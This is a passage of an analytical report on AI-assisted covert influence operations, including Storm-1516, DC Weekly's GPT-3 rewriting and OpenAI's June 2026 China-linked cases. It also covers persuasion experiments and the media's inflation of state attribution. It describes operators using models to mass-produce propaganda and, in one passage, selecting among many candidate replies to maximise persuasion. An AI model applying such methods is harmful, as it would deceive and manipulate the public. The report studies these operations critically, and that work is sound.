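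DFRLab did not link the channels to any state. Advertisements ran on the videos, so the owners may have wanted money more than influence. One channel accounts for over a billion of the views. Some accounts existed for years before they seem to have switched to AI content in 2025, so the total may include views of older material. The case still suggests that audiences don't always ignore AI slop. YouTube's recommendations seem to have brought viewers to these channels, and each video cost so little that the owners could keep making more even if many failed.

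Storm-1516 challenges the finding of low impact more directly, because several governments and companies have tied it to the Russian state. It produced fake stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year before, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network that quarter, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, and one post about Moldova's president had at least 2.3 million views.

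DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It covers 45 campaigns against Armenia over a year, most of which tried to discredit Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. DFRLab examined 15 of the campaigns more closely and found 475 posts on X with 149.5 million views and 175,781 interactions, or about one interaction for every 850 views. The most viewed campaign, about a supposed handover of territory, had 24.13 million views and averaged 434 interactions per post. A rumour about Pashinyan's wife had seven million views but averaged 751 interactions per post.

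Nobody outside X can say how many of those views came from real people who read the post. DFRLab has moderate confidence that some of the accounts may have posted for money. At least seven belonged to a network of marketing accounts that Clemson's researchers had already found spreading Storm-1516 stories before Hungary's election. Paid accounts may have genuine followers, so payment alone doesn't make the views fake. But other signs of popularity can also be bought. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a centre in Latvia that studies strategic communications, bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube. The low rate of interaction doesn't show whether the views were real, because most people scroll past most posts and DFRLab gives no rate for ordinary political posts to compare it with.

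The role of AI is also uncertain. On three Armenian-language sites, DFRLab found fluent articles with stray Russian words, including a Russian stem for "headquarters" with a correct Armenian ending. It suspects an automated translation system but says the mechanism is unconfirmed. People also helped spread the stories. More than half of the stories DFRLab analysed first appeared in established Turkish outlets with real audiences, and Storm-1516's accounts on X then cited "Turkish media reports" as if they were independent confirmation. DFRLab did not establish that the outlets knowingly took part in this narrative laundering.

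This fits OpenAI's observation that operations that get press coverage tend to spread further. Uncritical coverage in a mainstream Turkish outlet would also meet Nimmo's test for Category Four, regardless of the view count on X. But 91 percent of the posts in the sample were in English, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. DFRLab concluded that the operators mainly wanted to change how foreigners saw Armenia, so researchers could learn little about Armenian voters even from an accurate count of the views.

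### A propaganda site before and after AI

Counts of views and likes can't isolate what AI added. Clemson's researchers had an unusual opportunity to do so with DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news site. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site had published before the BBC and Clemson exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

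Until September 20, the operators copied articles from sites such as the Russian state broadcaster RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced some of the names. After that date, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One of the first rewritten articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes show that the operators asked for a cynical tone towards the US government and used AI to score articles for selection.

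Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months for this comparison, because output had dropped in the two months before the change and including them would have exaggerated the gain. The range of topics widened too. The operators could now take a neutral article from a mainstream outlet and add the slant themselves, so they no longer depended on a few partisan sources.

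To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model therefore let the operators publish more without an obvious loss of quality, though 880 people are too few to rule out a small loss. The operators had also stolen the older articles from other writers, so the study doesn't compare the newer articles with propaganda the operators wrote themselves. The researchers acknowledge that something else at the site may also have changed in September.

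The study has no audience figures for the AI-written articles, and they may not have needed many readers. Wack and colleagues think these routine articles served mainly to make the site look real. An investigator who counted their likes would have missed that purpose. Alongside them, the operators placed more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, among them members of Congress, repeated that story on social media.

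### Persuading people who have to read

Experimenters can measure opinions directly because they choose who reads what. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT existed. They took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably aligned with Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write new articles on the same subjects. Each person read articles on two of the subjects and rated claims about the other four without reading about them. Those ratings served as the control.

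| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, after removing two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

A little human editing was therefore enough to match the original. The topics were fairly obscure, such as a claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and people may be easier to persuade on questions they have never considered.

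Later experiments used newer models and let people talk to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent further than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on a 100-point scale, while telling the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence added more than two points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

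Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model generate at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o. The result bears on which operators AI companies can catch, because a model of that size can run on a private computer, where Olejnik expects serious operators to work.

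*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. In August 2025, the researchers assigned some of their American participants to a chat about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college tuition, and others to a short video making the same case. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots were also more persuasive on the minimum wage, but a technical fault had left the video for that issue blank, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study. A typical chat included over 600 words from the model, far more than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and the extra time and attention may explain part of the gap.

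These large effects are compatible with the companies' low ratings. Participants had agreed to take a survey and were shown the text, whereas an operator must first find readers. An article that wins over 19 of every 100 readers, as GPT-3's did, would persuade about ten people if 50 read it and 19,000 if 100,000 did. For the results of the conversation experiments to apply, people must also answer the fake persona and keep talking. The influence-for-hire business that Anthropic exposed came closest to meeting this condition, since it replied patiently to real accounts, and a small audience is least reassuring in a case like that.

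### The forecast of 2023

In January 2023, researchers from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory forecast how language models would change influence operations. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's summary, the researchers expected more operators, more outsourcing, larger and more efficient campaigns, and messages that were more credible, more persuasive and harder to discover.

The evidence best supports the prediction about scale. DC Weekly more than doubled its output, and CopyCop set up over 200 websites in 2025. There is also evidence of outsourcing in Sneer Review and in the for-hire cases that the AI companies have reported. The evidence on persuasion is less clear. The experiments suggest that the newest models can be more persuasive than ordinary campaign material, but the one field comparison, at DC Weekly, found no improvement. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged in November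 2025, before Storm-1516's Armenian campaigns peaked, that expectations of more sophisticated operations were "largely overstated".

The prediction about discovery is almost impossible to test with published cases, because all of those operations were discovered. Careless use of AI has sometimes made discovery easier, as when CopyCop left prompts in its articles. But the Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines placed articles for more than a year before OpenAI exposed them.

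### From views to changed minds

No study has yet followed a covert AI-assisted campaign from the prompt to a change in what its audience believes. AI companies have the prompts, and field investigators can collect the posts, the links between accounts and the public reactions, but neither can tell whether people who read a post without reacting changed their minds. A before-and-after study can show how using a model changed a campaign's output, if investigators save the material before the operators delete it. An experiment can show that a text persuades people, but not how many would have seen it outside the experiment.

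To measure how Storm-1516 affected Armenia's reputation, researchers would need to know which users saw its posts, then survey them and similar users who had not. X holds the records of who saw the posts. Even the narrower request in the Berlin case, for data on a single country's elections, required a court order.

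## Whether naming states clarifies or inflates the threat

Most takedown reports name a country, but the claims they make about its role vary widely in strength. The weakest claim is that people in that country ran the accounts. Stronger claims are that the operators worked for a contractor with government clients, or that a government ordered the campaign. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, a contractor that works for a provincial government may also take private customers, or run a campaign nobody asked for to impress a future client.

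In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes that in the takedowns she analysed at Stanford, Twitter's technical data might make the company confident that a network operated from China, but did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. OpenAI can also read the work reports, including boasts, that some operators paste into ChatGPT.

### Two campaigns about American technology

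OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, shows how these claims can differ within a single publication. It covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts. The first group ran a campaign that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", generating comments and images claiming that data centres were raising American families' electricity bills. The operators used a real regional newspaper's reporting as the basis for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, which pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. X accounts that were probably fake posted the results beside links to real news stories. The same operators also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

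The "Tech and Tariffs" operators made cartoons and comments attacking US trade and technology policy. They told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Some of the X accounts that shared their posts also falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data, so the campaign OpenAI was investigating also targeted OpenAI.

Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs. OpenAI thought the Data Center Bandwagon operators were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It did not name the company or explain how it knew about the clients. The Tech and Tariffs users asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and police incidents, in language typical of China's public security system. One of them called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI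 could not establish which institution these users belonged to.

| | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Did people in China run the accounts? | Likely | Likely |
| Whom did they work for? | Likely a private company with provincial government clients | Unknown, with signs of a link to public security |
| Did a government order the campaign? | OpenAI does not say so | OpenAI does not say so |
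| Breakout category | 2 | 1 |

The two ratings come from CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about the report. OpenAI's report includes an impact section only for Tech and Tariffs, which it puts in Category One, so the Category Two rating presumably belongs to Data Center Bandwagon. That rating would fit a campaign that posted on several platforms without reaching anyone new. Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the operation succeeded in interfering in it.

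OpenAI has a great deal of money at stake in that debate. Fortune's *I Met Sam Altman in Texas* (2025) puts Stargate, the company's data centre programme with Oracle and others, at hundreds of billions of dollars. In August 2026 a group with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). CyberScoop called the company "not a neutral party", but noted that the report did not blame foreign propaganda for the opposition. OpenAI could easily have claimed more. Its interests may show more in its decision to publish a separate report on two campaigns with almost no audience, and in its description of data centres as a foundation of "the broader democratic AI ecosystem".

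### How the qualifications disappeared

Some coverage kept OpenAI's distinctions. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* linked the data centre group to a government contractor and noted that OpenAI could not directly attribute the other group. Other coverage made stronger claims. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) wrote in the opening sentence of *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that China was "likely" behind the operation, but the headline omitted "likely". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the operators "state-backed Chinese hackers", although OpenAI had not accused them of hacking.

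The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, went furthest in tying the campaign to the Chinese government. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) describes the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing". It also quotes OpenAI's phrase about "testing narratives against AI infrastructure" but attributes the testing to Beijing, whereas OpenAI attributed it to "PRC-origin influence operators". The brief leaves out OpenAI's finding that the campaign had not broken out to a wider audience.

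Other headlines inflated the effect, including Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) and SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. The SlashGear headline is stranger because its article reports a Category One rating and explains that this is the lowest on the scale.

OpenAI is partly responsible. It is careful when describing who the operators were, but it opens the report with the threat from authoritarian regimes and ends with how such narratives could help Beijing gain an advantage in AI. A reader who skipped the middle could reasonably conclude that the Chinese government had ordered both campaigns.

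### What politicians and industry did with the report

The idea that China was behind opposition to data centres was already popular when OpenAI published its report. In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, had alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together against data centres. In the week before OpenAI's report, House Republicans were claiming "strong evidence" of foreign influence, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that technology trade groups were making a similar case, and that critics replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman.

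Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for an investigation on the day OpenAI's report came out, but his letter (Cotton, 2026) relies on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and does not mention OpenAI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, did respond to OpenAI that day. The committee's statement (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026) acknowledges that the campaigns got no authentic engagement and that Americans have legitimate questions about data centres, but also blames the Chinese Communist Party for exploiting the debate.

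Six weeks later, six members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) were less careful in a letter to the Justice Department. They cite OpenAI's report in their first footnote, then ask for an investigation of advocacy groups and nonprofits that may have broken disclosure laws. The report is about fake accounts and contains nothing about nonprofits or payments to activists. The members also do not mention the report's finding on impact.

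In late August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported the news, then cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. DiResta complained that politicians were already citing 200,000 accounts instead of 200. She added that Linvill, at Clemson, had reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience.

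Linvill had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort before that. "We haven't found much," he said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story. In his view, China cares much more about what Americans think of China than what they think of their neighbours. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw no need for them because so many real people already held these opinions.

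### Richards, Alethea and the dismissal of dissent

Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, argues that "once tied to foreign influence, dissent becomes easier to dismiss". He opens with Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, who accused local opponents of acting as proxies for China. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit. He had spoken of millions from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR found that one of the groups he accused had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other recent years. O'Leary made the accusation in May, so OpenAI's report did not contribute to it.

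Richards mainly criticises *How State Actors and AI Slop Are Amplifying Data Center Revolt*, an analysis by Alethea, a company that sells online threat monitoring. It covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media coverage, covert operations and AI-generated posts from the first half of 2026. Richards objects to putting such different things in one category, though he does not dispute the facts. Much of the material was accurate American journalism that foreign outlets had translated or reposted, often for readers outside the United States. Pro-Russian accounts, for instance, shared thermal images of data centres that the American broadcaster PBS had filmed. The clearest fabrications it describes came from Storm-1516, which invented an earthquake forecast for a data centre site in Armenia, not the United States.

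Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that "to suggest so would be dishonest". It also agreed that foreign actors often don't bother with falsehoods, probably because they don't need them. Yet Alethea warns in the analysis that the activity, "left unchecked", adds up to stalled permits and radicalised opposition, and that although one AI-narrated video is unlikely to change anyone's mind, a hundred shown in the same zip code can. Alethea gives no evidence for these claims about impact, and it ends the page with an offer of its services.

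Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), an August update, counts roughly 700 mentions of data centres in the three countries' state media, or about four a day. It does not compare that count with the outlets' total output or with American coverage of the same subject, so the count can't show that the attention was unusual. The update also describes one of the ChatGPT comic strips but omits OpenAI's finding that the campaign was ineffective. Alethea does say plainly in both versions that the local opposition is real. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, illustrates the breadth of that opposition with a Gallup poll in which 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre where they live.

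OpenAI's report avoids most of what Richards dislikes in Alethea's. It covers covert accounts, excludes ordinary state media and states what the campaigns achieved. His point about dissent still applies, because a politician can use a true finding about a few fake accounts to cast doubt on everyone who shares the views those accounts posted.

### When exposure is good for business

Perception hacking means making people believe that an operation is more powerful than it is, so that the belief itself causes harm. The best evidence that publicity can help an operation comes from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor behind Doppelgänger, an operation that cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. In 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists in Germany and Estonia about 3,000 of the contractor's files. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation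 at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed them on the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

One spreadsheet in the files listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video made for the Russian presidential administration mentioned the agency's exposure and the name Doppelgänger in its first sentence. In some internal reports, the agency boasted about the coverage before giving any figures for what it had done. Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, and that exposure now "helps an active measure". "Active measure" is the Soviet term for this kind of covert work.

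The files are good evidence that the agency used Western alarm to sell itself, but much weaker evidence that the alarm made its propaganda more effective abroad. Rid found the agency's claims so careless that he would not accept them as proof of what it had done. He also thought the United States had become a harder target since 2016, partly because journalists now watch for disinformation, which is a benefit of exposure.

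The attention has not stopped the agency. Documents reviewed by Bloomberg in 2026 include plans for a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, even though the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned the agency. The Data Center Bandwagon operators also wrote work reports and apparently had government clients, so an American headline about China "fueling" a national revolt could be useful to them in the same way, though nobody has shown that they used one.

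### Experiments on warnings

Experiments on warnings give some support to both sides. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) divided about 1,800 Americans into three groups. One read an alarmist article about disinformation, another read a balanced article that also explained disinformation's limited reach, and the third read nothing. The alarmist article increased the perceived danger of disinformation and support for heavy restrictions on online speech, and lowered satisfaction with American democracy. It did not significantly change support for democracy as a system. The balanced article lowered the perceived danger and did not increase support for restrictions. The effects were small, but participants read at most one short article, and most were already worried about disinformation.

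Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested several strategies for countering false claims, with about 6,100 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The strategies reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, an experiment on labels, gives more support to naming states. It found that people could become less likely to believe and share a political post from a pseudonymous account if a label identified the account as belonging to the Russian government. Because such a label applies to a particular post, it gives readers less reason to suspect everyone else who holds the same view. Saying that an account belongs to a government is also the strongest kind of attribution,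 and OpenAI did not go that far in either of its June cases.

A warning's effect on trust in elections seems to depend on what comes with it. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) describes a study in which people heard that they might encounter false claims of voter fraud and learned how officials keep elections secure. Their confidence in the results rose. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, attributes the increase to the new facts about security. A warning about foreign interference might work differently, especially if it didn't include such facts.

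### What a name makes possible

DiResta shares the worry about inflation but still wants companies to expose these networks. "Failed operations are still worth disrupting!" she writes. She also wants the public to know what happened "before foreign involvement becomes an excuse to dismiss genuine American opposition". She thinks some on the left made that mistake with Russian bots after 2016.

Attribution helps investigators connect cases, as OpenAI did when it tied the actor behind A2Z to the business Anthropic had exposed. DiResta thinks X's August takedown may have involved part of the network OpenAI described in June. She finds it remarkable that almost three months passed between the two announcements, since platforms used to discuss such cases with each other.

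Knowing the origin of an operation can also help its next targets prepare. OpenAI compared Tech and Tariffs with campaigns in 2022 against Lynas and other rare earths companies. Researchers had traced those campaigns to the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage. In both cases, fake accounts attacked foreign companies in an industry that a Chinese five-year plan had made a priority. The comparison gives other companies in such industries a reason to watch for fake accounts. But it is weak evidence of government direction, because the plans are public and a contractor can read them.

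Researchers can contest a claim that names a state if they have the data. In October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter had connected the networks to China and Iran. Stanford and DFRLab published their analysis within a week, including the limits of Twitter's attribution. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes, and DiResta's rule for such cases is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

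Outsiders can check much less of the June report. They can look for the posts in its screenshots, but they cannot check whether a Chinese company with provincial clients ran the campaign, because OpenAI did not name the company. The Chinese embassy in Washington, which therefore had no claim about a named company to answer, said it was unfamiliar with the research and objected to "groundless attacks or smears", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

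### Does an impact rating prevent inflation?

Publishing a rating beside the state's name seems the obvious remedy, and the balanced article in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment suggests that it can work on people who read both. The June case was a fair test of this outside the laboratory. Most news articles reported that the campaigns had little effect, and so did Moolenaar. But headlines tended to omit this finding, as did documents that asked the government to act, such as the FDD brief and the July letter. OpenAI also made the finding easier to omit by giving the data centre campaign, which got most of the attention, no category in its report.

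A rating is a less effective answer to the charge that naming states discredits domestic critics. In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an American Enterprise Institute essay, Rosen (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of no meaningful breakout and says the campaign seems to have had little effect. Rosen still argues that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had proposed a moratorium on data centres, are playing into Beijing's hands. That argument depends only on the politicians and the fake accounts sharing a position, so even the lowest possible rating would not have weakened it. Nimmo's statement that the debate already existed is a better answer, because it addresses where the critics' views came from.

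### Which operations get noticed

OpenAI describes its work as disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", and the cases that make news usually involve Russia, China or Iran. Its reports cover more countries than these, and the first included an operation from Israel. Stanford's analyses of platform takedowns also covered Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Venezuela, as well as contractors linked to the Pentagon. Operations from some countries may also be easier for OpenAI to detect. An operator in China breaks its rules just by logging in, which alerts the company in a way that a login from a permitted country doesn't.

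Press attention is even narrower. Goldstein and DiResta expected the Bangladeshi network, which had 3.4 million followers, to get little attention. The 200 accounts on X had almost no audience but got a headline about national rage. No American industry or politician had a use for a story about Bangladesh's party politics.

Other pages run from Bangladesh did get attention once they posted about American data centres. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI* found that many AI-generated images on such state-themed pages had thousands of likes, far more than the Chinese operators in OpenAI's reporting got. Sadek, of Graphika, said in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that the pages might exist only to make money, and that Americans were leading the online campaign against data centres. Alethea nevertheless included the pages in an analysis of how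 foreign states exploit the issue, although it had not linked them to one.

A commercial firm can escape notice even when a report names its country. Governments have sanctioned the Social Design Agency, whose name is public. FDD wants Chinese contractors sanctioned too, but sanctions require a named target, and OpenAI's report identifies the company behind Data Center Bandwagon only as a private Chinese technology company. Headlines focused on China, and the firm can bid for its next contract as before.
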